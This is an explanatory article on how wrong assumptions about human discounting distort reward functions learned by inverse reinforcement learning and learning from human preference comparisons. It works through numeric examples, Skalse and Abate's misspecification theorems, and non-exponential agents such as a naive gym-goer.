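# How discounting assumptions distort objectives learned from human behaviour and comparisons

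## Learning rewards from people, and where the discount enters

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which an algorithm infers a numerical objective from people's behaviour or judgements, so nobody has to write it by hand. The usual motive is that people can often recognise a task done well without being able to specify it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg.

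There are two main methods for learning rewards from people. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from demonstrations. The algorithm takes a record of what a person did and looks for a reward function, a rule that scores each step of behaviour, under which those actions make sense. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a Google Maps model as the largest published application of IRL they know of. Its developers fitted 360 million parameters to 110 million trips to learn how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Preference-based reinforcement learning starts from comparisons. A person picks the better of two short stretches of behaviour, and the algorithm looks for a reward function that explains the choices.

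Both methods have to assume how heavily people weigh delay before they can fit a reward, because different preferences can lead to the same choice. Someone who passes up a large later reward may care little about it, or may care about it a good deal but weigh delay heavily. If the assumed weighting is wrong, the error ends up in the fitted reward.

### Rewards, policies and return

The standard setting is a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state, the agent (a person or a machine) takes an action, and the world moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on the current state and the action. The reward function gives a number to each such step. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The return of a whole course of behaviour is the discounted sum of its rewards:

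G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + γ³R₃ + …

Here γ is the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, and at γ = 1 later rewards count as much as immediate ones. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return.

Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, and V(s) is the highest Q available in state s. Q(s, a) therefore equals the expected value of the immediate reward plus the discount factor γ times V of the next state. Because γ is applied again at every step, small differences in it compound over long delays.

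Whether a policy is optimal depends on both the reward function and the discount factor. Suppose an agent can have a reward of 1 now or a reward of 4 after three steps. (The numbers in this and later examples are illustrative and don't come from a published study.) At γ = 0.5 the later reward is worth 4 × 0.5³ = 0.5, so the agent should take the 1. At γ = 0.9 it is worth 4 × 0.729 = 2.92, so the agent should wait. The two options are equal at a γ of about 0.63. More generally, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) point out in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that changing either the reward or the discount factor while holding the other constant will often change which policies are optimal.

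### From behaviour to reward

Reinforcement learning derives a policy from a reward. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward from a person's behaviour, so it needs a behavioural model, an assumed link between what the person wants and what the person does. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) lists the three behavioural models in common use.

The simplest assumption is that the person always acts optimally, taking an action with the highest Q. An algorithm that relies on this has to treat every slip as something the person wanted.

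Boltzmann rationality allows for error. The probability of an action rises with its value:

P(a | s) ∝ exp(β Q(s, a))

A large β describes someone who almost always picks the best action, and a β near zero describes someone who picks almost at random. With two actions, the log odds of choosing one over the other are β times the difference between their Q values.

The third model is maximum causal entropy. Here the person maximises the expected return plus a bonus, weighted by a number α, for the entropy of the policy, which measures how evenly it spreads its probability over the actions. The resulting choice probabilities have the same exponential form as in Boltzmann rationality, but the two models value the future differently. Boltzmann rationality scores each action as if the person would behave perfectly from the next step onwards, while maximum causal entropy allows for randomness in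 later choices. Rawat and Rust show that economists had already reached the same formula by assuming that people always choose what is best for them but have passing tastes that an observer cannot see. Rawat and Rust prefer this explanation because it is not clear why anyone should care about the entropy of their own policy.

In all three models, the person's actions are evidence about Q, which depends on γ. We need further information to separate how much the person wants something from how much they mind waiting for it.

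A reward function is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would in principle determine it. Behaviour alone does not make the reward identifiable, even with the right discount factor, because there are more unknown rewards than free probabilities in a policy. With ten states and three actions, for example, there are thirty rewards to find, but a policy has only twenty free probabilities, since those in each state must sum to one. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states that once the transitions and the discount are fixed, behaviour identifies the reward exactly up to a state-dependent potential. Changing the reward by such a potential is called potential shaping, and it leaves the ranking of policies unchanged at that one discount factor.

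Economists usually close the gap by assuming that the reward of one "anchor" action in each state is known. Rawat and Rust call this far from innocuous, because a model with a wrong anchor can fit the observed behaviour perfectly and still predict the wrong behaviour once the environment changes. In an extreme case they give, the reward of every action equals the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it, and the maximum-entropy model reproduces the behaviour exactly. It follows from their equations that every future state then has a value of zero, so the discount factor γ has no effect and the fit is exact for any γ. So without some restriction on the reward, we cannot infer how a person discounts from their behaviour in a single environment.

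Misspecification is a separate problem from lack of identifiability, and more data fixes neither. Skalse and Abate describe misspecification with two functions, one for how a person's true reward produces behaviour and one for the learner's model of that process. Given unlimited data, the learner settles on a reward that produces the observed behaviour under its own model. If the two functions differ, the model is misspecified and that reward may not be the true one. Lack of identifiability alone leaves the true reward among the candidates, but a misspecified model can exclude it.

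### From comparisons to reward

In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and marked which clip was better. A short stretch of behaviour of this kind is a segment. The reward function had to predict the contractors' choices through this formula:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(ΣR_A) / (exp(ΣR_A) + exp(ΣR_B))

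ΣR_A is the sum of the rewards in segment A, called its partial return. The formula is a version of the 1952 Bradley–Terry model and is equivalent to applying the logistic function to the difference between the two sums. If the rewards add up to 3 in segment A and 2 in segment B, the model gives a 73% chance that the person prefers A. The algorithm adjusts the reward function until the predicted preferences match the recorded choices as closely as possible, while a standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy to maximize the predicted reward.

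The formula has no discount factor γ. Christiano and colleagues noted in a footnote that the omission could be read as modelling a person who is indifferent to when things happen within a segment, and that explicit discounting, or inferring the person's own discount function, would also have been reasonable. Knox and colleagues write out the discounted version, which weights the reward at step t of the segment by γᵗ, and list many later projects that kept the plain sum, including several of the best-known ones for training language models on human feedback.

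### Human, inference and planning discounts

So far γ has stood for three quantities that may well differ. The human discount is the weighting of delay the person actually used when acting or judging. The inference discount is the weighting the learning method assumes when it fits the reward. The planning discount is the weighting an engineer sets when training a policy on the fitted reward.

These discounts can easily differ, as they did in the experiments of Christiano and colleagues. The inference discount was 1, while the planning discount was 0.995 for the robots and 0.99 for the Atari games. The researchers adopted the planning discounts with a set of other parameters that had worked well on ordinary reinforcement learning tasks. Nobody measured the human discount. Knox and colleagues suspect that learning would go best if the inference and planning discounts both equalled the human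 one, but they call this guidance speculative and note that a rater's discount can't be observed.

Engineers choose planning discounts that no person would endorse partly because their algorithms work better with them. Rawat and Rust explain that the basic method for computing values converges at a rate set by γ, and very slowly when γ is close to 1. Cutting the initial error to a thousandth takes about 66 rounds at γ = 0.9 and nearly 690 at γ = 0.99. Knox and colleagues write that current deep reinforcement learning needs discount factors artificially lower than the task's true one, a weakness they expect to be temporary. A planning discount chosen for such reasons gives no information about any person.

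The discount used for inference often has no better justification. According to *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), many IRL algorithms treat the true discount factor behind the demonstrations as known. Researchers know it in a simulation because they chose it, but a real driver or shopper doesn't supply one, and the easiest option is to copy the value already in the training code. Skalse and Abate note that researchers typically select γ "in a somewhat arbitrary way" and that it can be hard to establish afterwards which γ was behind a given policy.

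Methods that learn from comparisons usually assume γ = 1 within a segment. This may be nearly true for the clips in the 2017 experiments, since people probably discount very little over a second and a half, but it is harder to defend for longer segments. Even in short clips, the assumption conflicts with the discount used for planning. A robotics clip could last 60 steps, and planning with γ = 0.995 gives a reward 60 steps away a weight of only 0.74, whereas fitting gave it full weight. A single-step segment contains no delay, so fitting doesn't depend on γ, and whoever trains the policy has to get γ from somewhere else.

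The summed formula also gives no weight to anything after the last frame. Christiano and colleagues tried to make their raters do the same by telling them to judge only events they saw in the clip. This instruction can help, but a rater who sees a robot tipping over may well count the fall that is about to happen. Knox and colleagues propose modelling preferences by regret instead, which measures how far the actions in a segment fall short of the best available ones once later consequences are counted.

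Discounting exponentially with a single γ also means that each further step of delay reduces a reward's weight by the same proportion, whether the step comes tomorrow or in ten years. Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that most IRL work assumes this, although much behavioural research suggests that hyperbolic discounting, in which the weight falls steeply at first and more gently later, describes people better. Knox and colleagues are therefore sceptical of hard-coding any γ below 1 when fitting a reward, except perhaps for people trained to discount exponentially, as in some financial settings. If they are right, choosing γ more carefully will not be enough, because no single value describes the person.

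### A delayed reward, misread

The earlier choice between 1 now and 4 after three steps shows what a wrong inference discount does. Suppose the person has a human discount of 0.5 and chooses by the Boltzmann formula with β = 1. The later reward is worth 4 × 0.5³ = 0.5 to this person, so the log-odds of choosing "now" are 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the person takes the immediate reward about 62% of the time.

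An observer watches many such choices and measures the 62% accurately. The observer knows that β is 1 and that the immediate reward is 1, but assumes γ = 0.9. The unknown later reward x must then satisfy 1 − 0.729x = 0.5, which gives x = 0.686, whereas the true value is 4. The observer cannot detect the mistake from the data, because a reward of 0.686 with γ = 0.9 gives the same 62%.

With a delay of only one step, the later reward is worth 0.5 × 4 = 2 to the person, against 1 for the immediate reward, so waiting is better, and the person waits about 73% of the time. Under the learned objective, the later reward is worth only 0.9 × 0.686 = 0.617 against 1, so a policy that maximises this objective takes the immediate reward. The observer's model predicts that the person will take the immediate reward about 59% of the time.

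Correcting the planning discount afterwards does not help. At γ = 0.5, the learned later reward is worth even less, 0.343. No planning discount fixes the error, because the observer has mistaken the person's impatience for a lack of interest in the later outcome. Even with no delay, the learned objective ranks the outcome that the person values at 4 below the one the person values at 1.

### Two ways to diverge from what people want

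A learned reward can diverge from human preferences in two senses, and the reward in the example does so in both. The first is predictive failure, where the reward and its discount wrongly forecast what the person will choose in a setting that the training data did not cover, such as the one-step delay. A researcher can test for this by observing what the person chooses.

The other sense concerns the person's considered judgement, meaning what they would stand by after reflection. Skalse and Abate make a related distinction between two uses of IRL. In imitation learning, it hardly matters whether the learned reward matches the demonstrator's true intentions, as long as it helps to reproduce the behaviour. Skalse and Abate are concerned with the other use, finding out what someone wants, where the aim is for the reward to match those intentions.

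Predicting a person's choices correctly does not guarantee that a system will serve them well. Suppose a better observer assumes γ = 0.5, correctly recovers the reward of 4, and predicts the person's choices at every delay. A system that plans with this reward and γ = 0.5 will take the 1 whenever the 4 is three steps off, just as the person usually does. Whether that serves the person depends on whether they regard their impatience as a preference or a weakness. Planning with γ = 0.9 on the same reward would be better for someone who regularly regrets not waiting, but it would overrule someone who is content to have the 1 now. The observer cannot tell from the choices alone which of the two the person is.

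## Theory: demonstrations read with the wrong discount factor

In Rawat and Rust's extreme case, each action's reward is the logarithm of its probability, and every discount factor γ fits the behaviour. This reward is one of a much larger family of rewards that all explain the same behaviour.

### Every discount factor fits

Take a person who follows the maximum-causal-entropy model with entropy weight α, and let π(a|s) be the probability that the person takes action a in state s. Choose any discount factor γ and any function V that assigns a number to each state. Then this reward reproduces the person's behaviour exactly:

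R(s, a) = α log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)]

Here s′ is the next state and E averages over the places where the action might lead.

The result follows from the definition of the model in Skalse and Abate's long 2024 paper. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(Q/α), where Q is the action's reward plus γ times the average value of the next state, including the entropy bonus. The value of a state is α times the logarithm of the sum of exp(Q/α) over its actions. If V gives these values, adding γE[V(s′)] to the reward above cancels its last term and leaves Q(s, a) = α log π(a|s) + V(s). Then exp(Q/α) equals π(a|s) times exp(V(s)/α). The second factor is the same for every action in a state, so the model predicts π. Since the probabilities sum to one, the formula for the value of a state gives V(s), as assumed.

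This argument holds for any γ. Suppose α = 1 and a person goes left 80% of the time and right 20% of the time. With V = 0 everywhere, the rewards are log 0.8 = −0.22 for left and log 0.2 = −1.61 for right, and nothing that happens later affects the choice. But an observer who assumes γ = 0.9 could equally conclude that going left gives a reward of −9.22 now and 10 on the next step, since −9.22 + 0.9 × 10 = −0.22. At γ = 0.5, the immediate reward would be −5.22 and the later reward again 10. All three accounts predict that the person goes left 80% of the time, so more observations of this choice would make the 80% estimate more precise but could not show which account is right.

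The same freedom exists under Boltzmann rationality. Skalse and Abate (2023) point out that if a policy gives every action nonzero probability, some Q function explains it, and that every Q function corresponds to some reward. This is true at each discount factor. Econometricians have found conditions under which behaviour does identify the discount factor, but they need assumptions beyond the choices themselves.

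### Why the original task hides the error

If an observer assumes the wrong γ, fits a reward, and tests it by planning with the same γ in the same environment, the test succeeds because the fitted reward reproduces π by construction. If the person is Boltzmann rational, the optimal policy is also correct. The person's most probable action in each state is the one with the highest Q, and that action must also have the highest Q under the fitted reward, whatever γ the observer assumed.

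If V in the formula is the person's own valuation of each state, the fitted reward for an action differs from the true reward by the average value of the next state times the gap between the discounts (human minus inference). Suppose the human discount is 0.95, the observer assumes 0.9, and an action with no reward of its own leads to a state where the person collects 100 and the task ends. The action is worth 95 to the person. The observer can attribute only 90 of that to the later reward, so credits the other 5 to the action itself.

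Both accounts agree until the environment changes. Suppose the action now leads to an empty state, and another action gives a reward of 3. The person would take the second action, but a policy trained on the fitted reward would take the first, because that reward function still assigns it 5.

Changing the planning discount can also expose the error. Suppose an engineer learns that the human discount is really 0.95 and starts planning with it, but keeps the fitted reward, which still compensates for the old discount. In the original environment the action is now worth 5 + 95 = 100, so the policy passes up an immediate 97 that the person would have taken.

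Some of this trouble remains even when the inference discount is right. Skalse and Abate conclude that if the observer also knows the transitions, and the person follows the Boltzmann or maximum-entropy model, the remaining ambiguity is harmless as long as the reward is used only in the environment where the observer learned it. But their 2023 paper shows that none of the standard models can guarantee even the correct optimal policies after a change in the transitions or the discount. Only a change in where the task starts is always safe. An engineer who infers a reward with the correct γ but plans with a lower one to make training easier therefore loses the guarantee.

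### Potential shaping

The free function V in the formula is an instance of potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999 as a way to speed up reinforcement learning without changing its result. It assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to each state and changes the reward to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains γΦ on entering a state and loses Φ on leaving it one step later. Discounting by γ reduces that loss to γΦ, so the two cancel. Whatever the agent does, only −Φ of the starting state remains. Every policy's return changes by this same amount, so the ranking of policies does not change.

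The cancellation works only at the γ that appears in the formula. If someone evaluates the new reward at another discount factor δ, a course of behaviour that visits states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on changes in value by

−Φ(s₀) + (γ − δ)[Φ(s₁) + δΦ(s₂) + δ²Φ(s₃) + …]

The part in square brackets depends on where the agent goes, so the ranking can change.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) illustrates this with a three-state environment. The agent starts in s₀ and can go straight to s₂ or take a detour through s₁. The paper uses only symbols, but suppose the direct route gives a reward of 1, and the detour gives 0 on its first leg and 2 on its second. At γ = 0.9 the detour is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so it is the better route.

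Now shape this reward at γ = 0.9, with a potential of 20 in s₁ and 0 elsewhere. The first leg of the detour rises by 0.9 × 20 to 18, and the second falls by 20 to −18:

| Reward function | Direct route | Detour, leg by leg | Detour at γ = 0.9 | Detour at γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 0, then 2 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| Shaped | 1 | 18, then −18 | 1.8 | 0.9 |

At γ = 0.9, nobody could distinguish the two rewards by observing behaviour, because a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 takes the detour about 69% of the time under either. At γ = 0.95, the original reward still favours the detour, but the shaped reward favours the direct route.

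The observer in this example may have had the right discount and changed it only for planning. Using the wrong discount for inference can lead to the same result. Suppose the person has the original reward and a discount of 0.95, so the detour is worth 1.9 to them, but the observer assumes 0.9. The observer needs rewards for the two legs whose discounted sum is 1.9 at γ = 0.9. One solution is 0 and 2.11, which is nearly right. Another is 19.9 and −20. At the person's own discount of 0.95, the second solution values the detour at 0.9, below the 1 of the direct route, so it reverses the person's preference. Both solutions fit the same data under the same mistaken γ, so which one the observer learns depends on the learning algorithm, for example on whether it penalises large rewards.

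### No guarantee, however small the error

In 2023, Skalse and Abate proved that a reward learned with the wrong discount factor is not guaranteed to have the same optimal policies as the true reward. Their test required an exact match, so a nearly correct reward would fail it just as a useless one would. They added that if the assumed and true discount factors were close, the optimal policies and the ranking of policies would "presumably" be similar, but left the question for later work.

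To answer this, Skalse and Abate needed a measure of how far apart two rewards are. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan had used the ordinary distance between lists of numbers in their bounds on reward error. Skalse and Abate object that this distance can be badly misleading. Multiplying a reward by a thousand puts it far from the original without changing how it ranks policies, while a tiny reward and its negative are close together but rank policies in opposite orders.

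They use a STARC distance instead (the name stands for Standardised Reward Comparison). It takes three steps to calculate:

1. Take all the rewards that differ from the given one only by potential shaping, or by moving reward between an action's possible next states without changing its expected reward. Keep the smallest of them, measured by ordinary length.
2. Divide it by its length, so that scale no longer matters.
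3. Do the same for the other reward, and halve the ordinary distance between the two results.

A distance of 0 means that the two rewards rank all policies in the same order, and 1 means that they rank them in opposite orders. The distance depends on the transitions and on a single discount factor used for both rewards.

Skalse and Abate describe rewards at a distance of 0.5 as nearly orthogonal, meaning roughly unrelated. This seems a little too strong, because by their own formula orthogonal rewards are about 0.71 apart. A distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, which leaves a fair amount of agreement. But 0.5 is a natural benchmark because it is the distance between any reward that ranks some policies above others and one that ranks all policies equally. An observer who ignored the data and always returned a reward of zero would therefore never be further than 0.5 from the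 true reward.

Their Theorem 4 concerns an observer who assumes a discount factor γ₁ when the person uses γ₂. If the two differ at all, the learned reward cannot be guaranteed to lie within a distance ε of the true one for any ε below 0.5. This holds whichever discount factor is used to measure the distance, including γ₁ and γ₂. In the worst case, an observer with a slightly wrong discount factor has no better guarantee than one who learned nothing.

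The theorem has three main conditions:

- **Shaping must not affect behaviour.** The behavioural model must predict the same policy for two rewards that differ by potential shaping at the model's discount factor. Optimality, Boltzmann rationality and maximum causal entropy all meet this condition, and Skalse and Abate expect the same of any model with exponential discounting.
- **Actions must have consequences.** In at least one state, the choice of action must affect where the agent goes next.
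- **Any reward must be possible.** The true reward and the learned one can be any function of the state, the action and the next state.

Skalse and Abate's definition of a guarantee also requires the observer's model to work when it is correctly specified and to be able to explain any behaviour the person might produce.

The proof uses a reward that is pure potential shaping at one discount factor, together with its negative. At that discount factor, neither reward affects behaviour. At any other, they represent exactly opposite preferences and are a distance of 1 apart. If the shaping is at the human discount and we measure distance at another, two people with these opposite rewards behave identically. The observer must therefore return the same reward for both, and it must be at least 0.5 from one of them. If the shaping is at the inference discount and we measure at another, the two rewards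 are indistinguishable under the observer's model, and every guarantee below 1 fails. The human and inference discounts differ, so the discount used for measuring can match at most one of them, and at least one of these problems always arises.

The people in the first case are unusual because, at their own discount, they don't care what happens, but the result holds for other people too. We can add a multiple of the pure shaping reward to anyone's reward, or subtract the same multiple, without changing their behaviour at the original discount. At another discount, a large enough multiple makes the two resulting rewards as close to opposite as we like.

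### Why a wrong temperature is harmless

Unlike an error in the discount factor, an error in the Boltzmann model's β (called the temperature parameter in IRL papers) is harmless, because only the product βQ affects the predicted choice. If the true β is 1 and the observer assumes 2, the observer infers rewards half their true size. Halving every reward does not change the ranking of policies, so the STARC distance between the true and inferred rewards is 0.

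Skalse and Abate proved in 2023 that rewards learned using the Boltzmann model still rank all policies correctly when β is wrong, whatever the size of the error. They proved the same for the entropy weight α in the maximum-entropy model. The size of the rewards is still wrong, which would matter if someone added them to rewards from another source. The guarantee also requires β to be the same in every state, so it doesn't cover a person who chooses carefully in some states and carelessly in others. Skalse and Abate show that any other error in the Boltzmann model can make the ranking wrong.

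A mistake about β scales all the rewards by the same factor, while a mistake about γ changes some more than others, depending on what comes after them.

### How much the worst case matters

A theorem about the worst case over all rewards need not describe a typical case. In the three-state example, with shaping at 0.9 and planning at 0.95, the potential in s₁ has to exceed 18 to reverse the ranking, although no reward in the original task is larger than 2. The required potential grows as the two discounts get closer, to more than 82 at a planning discount of 0.91 and more than 802 at 0.901. The theorem requires only that some potential be large enough, and one always is, however close the discounts are. But an algorithm that limits the size of rewards would never return most of these shaped rewards. If no reward in the example may exceed 5 in either direction, shaping at s₁ cannot reverse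 the ranking at any planning discount above 0.9. With a limit of 10, it can do so only if the planning discount is above about 0.988.

A limit on size gives less protection in long tasks, because the effect of the shaping accumulates. Suppose a region where the agent may stay for good has a potential of 10, and the shaping uses γ = 0.98. The agent receives 9.8 for entering and then loses 0.2 on every step. Discounted at 0.98, the bonus and the losses cancel. Discounted at 0.99, the losses add up to 19.8, so the shaping lowers the value of entering and staying by 10. The same gap of 0.01 between 0.90 and 0.91 would change the value by only about 1.1. Discount factors of 0.99 and above are common in practice, so a gap that looks negligible can have a large effect.

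There is also little reason to expect the gap between the assumed and true discount factors to be small. Skalse and Abate cite a meta-analysis by Percoco and Nijkamp in which estimates of how people discount vary widely. The theorem holds even for arbitrarily close discount factors, but someone who fits a reward to real people will often be wrong by much more, and then a smaller shift is enough.

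Another limitation is that the STARC distance evaluates the true and learned rewards at one common discount factor. In practice, the true reward could be evaluated at the human discount and the learned reward at the inference discount, which makes the result much less alarming. The formula at the start of this section implies that, up to a constant, a policy's return under the learned reward is the discounted sum of α log π over the actions it takes, where π is still the person's observed policy. Its return under the true reward is the same sum, discounted at the human rate. The two sums converge as the discounts do, so for any two policies that differ in value to the person, the learned reward ranks them correctly once the discounts are close enough.

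The 2023 guess was therefore reasonable if the observer uses the learned reward with the discount that produced it, in the original environment. The 2024 theorem applies when someone separates them. This is a real danger because the main reason to learn a reward, rather than just copy the behaviour, is to use it somewhere else.

A large STARC distance also doesn't mean that the trained policy will be bad. Skalse and Abate bound the loss a person can suffer when someone replaces one policy with another that the learned reward rates at least as highly, measured as a share of the gap between the person's best and worst policies. This loss never exceeds a constant times the distance, so a small distance is good evidence of safety. For at least one pair of policies, the loss reaches a smaller constant times the distance. A large distance therefore shows only that some harmful replacement exists,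 and it may be between two policies that no training run would produce.

The standard is also so strict that the usual models fail it even with the correct discount. Skalse and Abate prove that if the predicted behaviour changes continuously with the reward, as it does under Boltzmann rationality and maximum causal entropy, then an arbitrarily small error in the observed policy rules out every guarantee below a distance of 1. Any finite set of demonstrations contains such an error. They find the same sensitivity as for the discount when the observer is slightly wrong about where actions lead. Failing this test therefore does not set the discount apart from other sources of error, though the theorem on discounting does show that perfect data would not prevent the failure.

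### Restricting the rewards

Skalse and Abate themselves raise the objection that their definition is worst-case, so a single counterexample rules out a guarantee even if the observer would do well for most rewards. They suggest considering only a class of rewards without such counterexamples, but warn that this is not straightforward because the class must still contain the person's true reward.

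Some common restrictions on the reward don't help. Suppose that in the three-state example the reward depends only on the state where the agent arrives. At γ = 0.9, the detour is better by 0.8 whether the rewards for s₁ and s₂ are 0.8 and 0 or −1.2 and −20. At γ = 0.95, the detour is still better by 0.8 with the first pair of rewards, but worse by 0.2 with the second.

A much tighter restriction can work. Skalse and Abate (2023) consider rewards that are zero except on a single transition, such as reaching a goal by a particular move. Shaping cannot turn one such reward into another, so the proof no longer applies, and a wrong discount may do no harm. They explain that the discount then no longer affects which policies are optimal. That is true if the agent can be sure where each action leads, but otherwise the discount can still affect the trade-off between speed and certainty. Suppose one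 route has a 50% chance of reaching the goal in one step and otherwise fails, while another reaches it for certain in five. The slow route is better at γ = 0.9, by 0.59 to 0.45, but the gamble is better at γ = 0.8, by 0.40 to 0.33.

Their other suggestion is to make the guarantee probabilistic. Suppose we know a set of likely rewards that contains the true one with 95% probability, and the algorithm always returns a reward from this set if one fits the data. If the model tolerates the wrong discount for every reward in the set, then the learned reward is close to the true one at least 95% of the time. Simple rewards are a natural choice for the set. In the three-state example, a preference for rewards with few non-zero entries would favour the original (1, 0 and 2) over its shaped version (1, 18 and −18).

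This argument is conditional, however, because someone still has to find a class of rewards broad enough to describe people and narrow enough to exclude the damaging pairs. Skalse and Abate show how a guarantee would follow from such a class, but they don't establish that low-complexity rewards form one.

Skalse and Abate bring these results together in their long paper and again conclude that even a mild error in γ can produce a very large error in the inferred reward. They report that many natural changes to their definitions lead to the same or closely similar results, which makes it less likely that the problem comes from one unfortunate choice of definition. All of this theory assumes that the person discounts exponentially and that the observer is wrong only about the value of γ. When they proved the theorem, Skalse and Abate left open whether something similar holds for people who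 discount hyperbolically.

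## Theory: people who do not discount exponentially

No single γ describes how a person discounts if they do not discount exponentially, and their preferences may reverse as time passes. If their preferences do reverse, it is unclear which ones a learned reward should represent.

### Preferences that reverse

A discount function d(t) gives the weight of a reward t steps away, with d(0) = 1. Exponential discounting is the case d(t) = γᵗ. Hyperbolic discounting uses d(t) = 1/(1 + kt), where a larger k means more impatience. At k = 1 the weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, so the first step of delay halves a reward's weight but the tenth reduces it by only about 9%. Bounded planning gives full weight to every reward up to step n and none to later rewards.

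Economists often use a simpler formula with a similar effect. It is exponential discounting with an extra penalty on every delayed reward. As Sarver (2024) explains in *Naive Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting*, the immediate reward has full weight and a reward t steps away has weight bδᵗ, where b and δ are both below 1. (Economists write β for b, but here β is the Boltzmann parameter.)

Many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but take $100 today over $110 tomorrow. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) uses this example to introduce time inconsistency, where a person's plans change although nothing unexpected has happened. Hyperbolic discounting can produce the reversal. With k = 0.2 per day, the $110 is worth more than the $100 when the $100 is 30 days away (15.3 against 14.3), but less on the day the $100 is due (91.7 against 100).

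Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, proved that exponential discounting is the only kind that rules out such reversals, provided that a reward's weight depends only on how far away it is. The choice between two rewards at delays t and t + 1 depends on the ratio d(t + 1)/d(t). One step later, the same rewards are at delays t − 1 and t, and the ratio is d(t)/d(t − 1). If these ratios differ, the preference between some pair of rewards will reverse. If they are all equal, each must equal d(1), so d(t) is d(1) to the power t. Not discounting at all (γ = 1) also rules out reversals. With hyperbolic discounting at k = 1, the ratios are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, so waiting one more step matters less the further off it is.

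The proviso about distance matters because people can also value something for its date. In Strotz's example, he might value champagne on a particular date in September more because the date is near or because it is his birthday, and only the first reason changes as the date approaches. Lattimore and Hutter let the weights depend on the agent's age as well, and prove that preferences stay consistent exactly when the weights used at each later time are a constant multiple of the original ones. Someone who gives full weight to everything before a fixed date and none to anything after it is therefore consistent without discounting exponentially. Bounded planning does not meet this condition because its cutoff moves forward with the person.

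In one of Lattimore and Hutter's examples, an agent can collect a reward of 1/2 now, 2/3 after one step, 3/4 after two, and so on, but only once. An agent that looks just one step ahead prefers 2/3 on the next step to 1/2 now, so it waits. On the next step it prefers 3/4 to 2/3 and waits again, and it continues this way without ever collecting a reward. An exponential discounter with γ = 0.9 would collect after two steps. An observer who assumed that the first agent was an optimal exponential discounter and that waiting was worth 0 would have to conclude that none of the rewards was worth more than 0.

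### A gym membership, misread

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) illustrates the problem with a person deciding whether to join a gym. Buying the membership gives a reward of −1. The person can then exercise, which gives −16, and receive the benefits on the next step, which give 30. The person can also go home before or after buying, which gives 0 and ends the task. The person discounts hyperbolically with k = 1.

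Before buying, the full plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, which is better than going home. But once the person has the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1. If the person did not foresee this change, they buy the membership and then go home.

No exponential discounter with these rewards would buy the membership and then go home. They would buy and exercise if γ were above about 0.59, and would not buy if it were lower. So an observer who assumes an optimal exponential discounter has to change the rewards to explain the behaviour. If going home is worth 0, the person's choice to go home after buying implies that having the membership leads to nothing better than 0. The observer must then conclude, whatever γ they assume, that buying is itself worth at least 0, although its true reward is −1.

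Allowing for random errors does not help. If the person chooses by the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, they buy about 73% of the time and exercise about 27% of the time after buying. An observer who fits the exponential Boltzmann model to these figures infers a reward of exactly 1 for buying, again at every γ. A system that maximises this learned reward would buy memberships for the person even from a gym that had closed, at a cost of 1 each time.

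### Three assumptions about foresight

The person in the example bought a membership because they wrongly expected to use it. With the same rewards and discount function, someone who knew themselves better would have behaved differently. An observer therefore needs to know how a person deals with their own changes of mind as well as how they discount. Skalse and Abate define three types of policy:

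- A **resolute** person makes the best plan as judged at the start and keeps to it, even when they would now prefer something else.
- A **naive** person makes the best plan as judged now and takes its first action, expecting to carry out the rest. They then repeat this at every step.
- A **sophisticated** person predicts what they will actually do later and chooses the best action given that prediction.

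Strotz had described similar people in 1955. His "spendthrift" fails to notice the conflict, while others recognise it and either bind themselves in advance or choose only plans they will follow. All three types behave identically under exponential discounting, because the best plan never changes. In the gym they all behave differently:

| Type | Value of buying | Value of exercising after buying | Behaviour |
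|---|---|---|---|
| Resolute | 1 | 2 | Buys and exercises |
| Naive | 1 | −1 | Buys and goes home |
| Sophisticated | −1 | −1 | Goes home without buying |

After buying, the resolute person still weights the exercise by 1/2 and its benefits by 1/3, so exercising is worth −8 + 10 = 2. The sophisticated person knows they would not use the membership, so for them buying it has a cost and no benefit.

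*Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) studies people who must do something exactly once and place extra weight on the present. Naive people, who don't foresee that they will have the same bias later, put off tasks with immediate costs. Sophisticated people, who do foresee it, delay less. But when the reward is immediate, sophistication makes people act too soon. Suppose someone can take 4 today, 7 tomorrow or 12 the day after, and on each day gives half weight to any later reward. The naive person passes up the 4, expecting to wait for the 12, but takes the 7 tomorrow. The sophisticated person knows that they would take the 7 tomorrow, which is worth only 3.5 to them today, so they take the 4. An observer could mistake this for a lack of interest in the 12.

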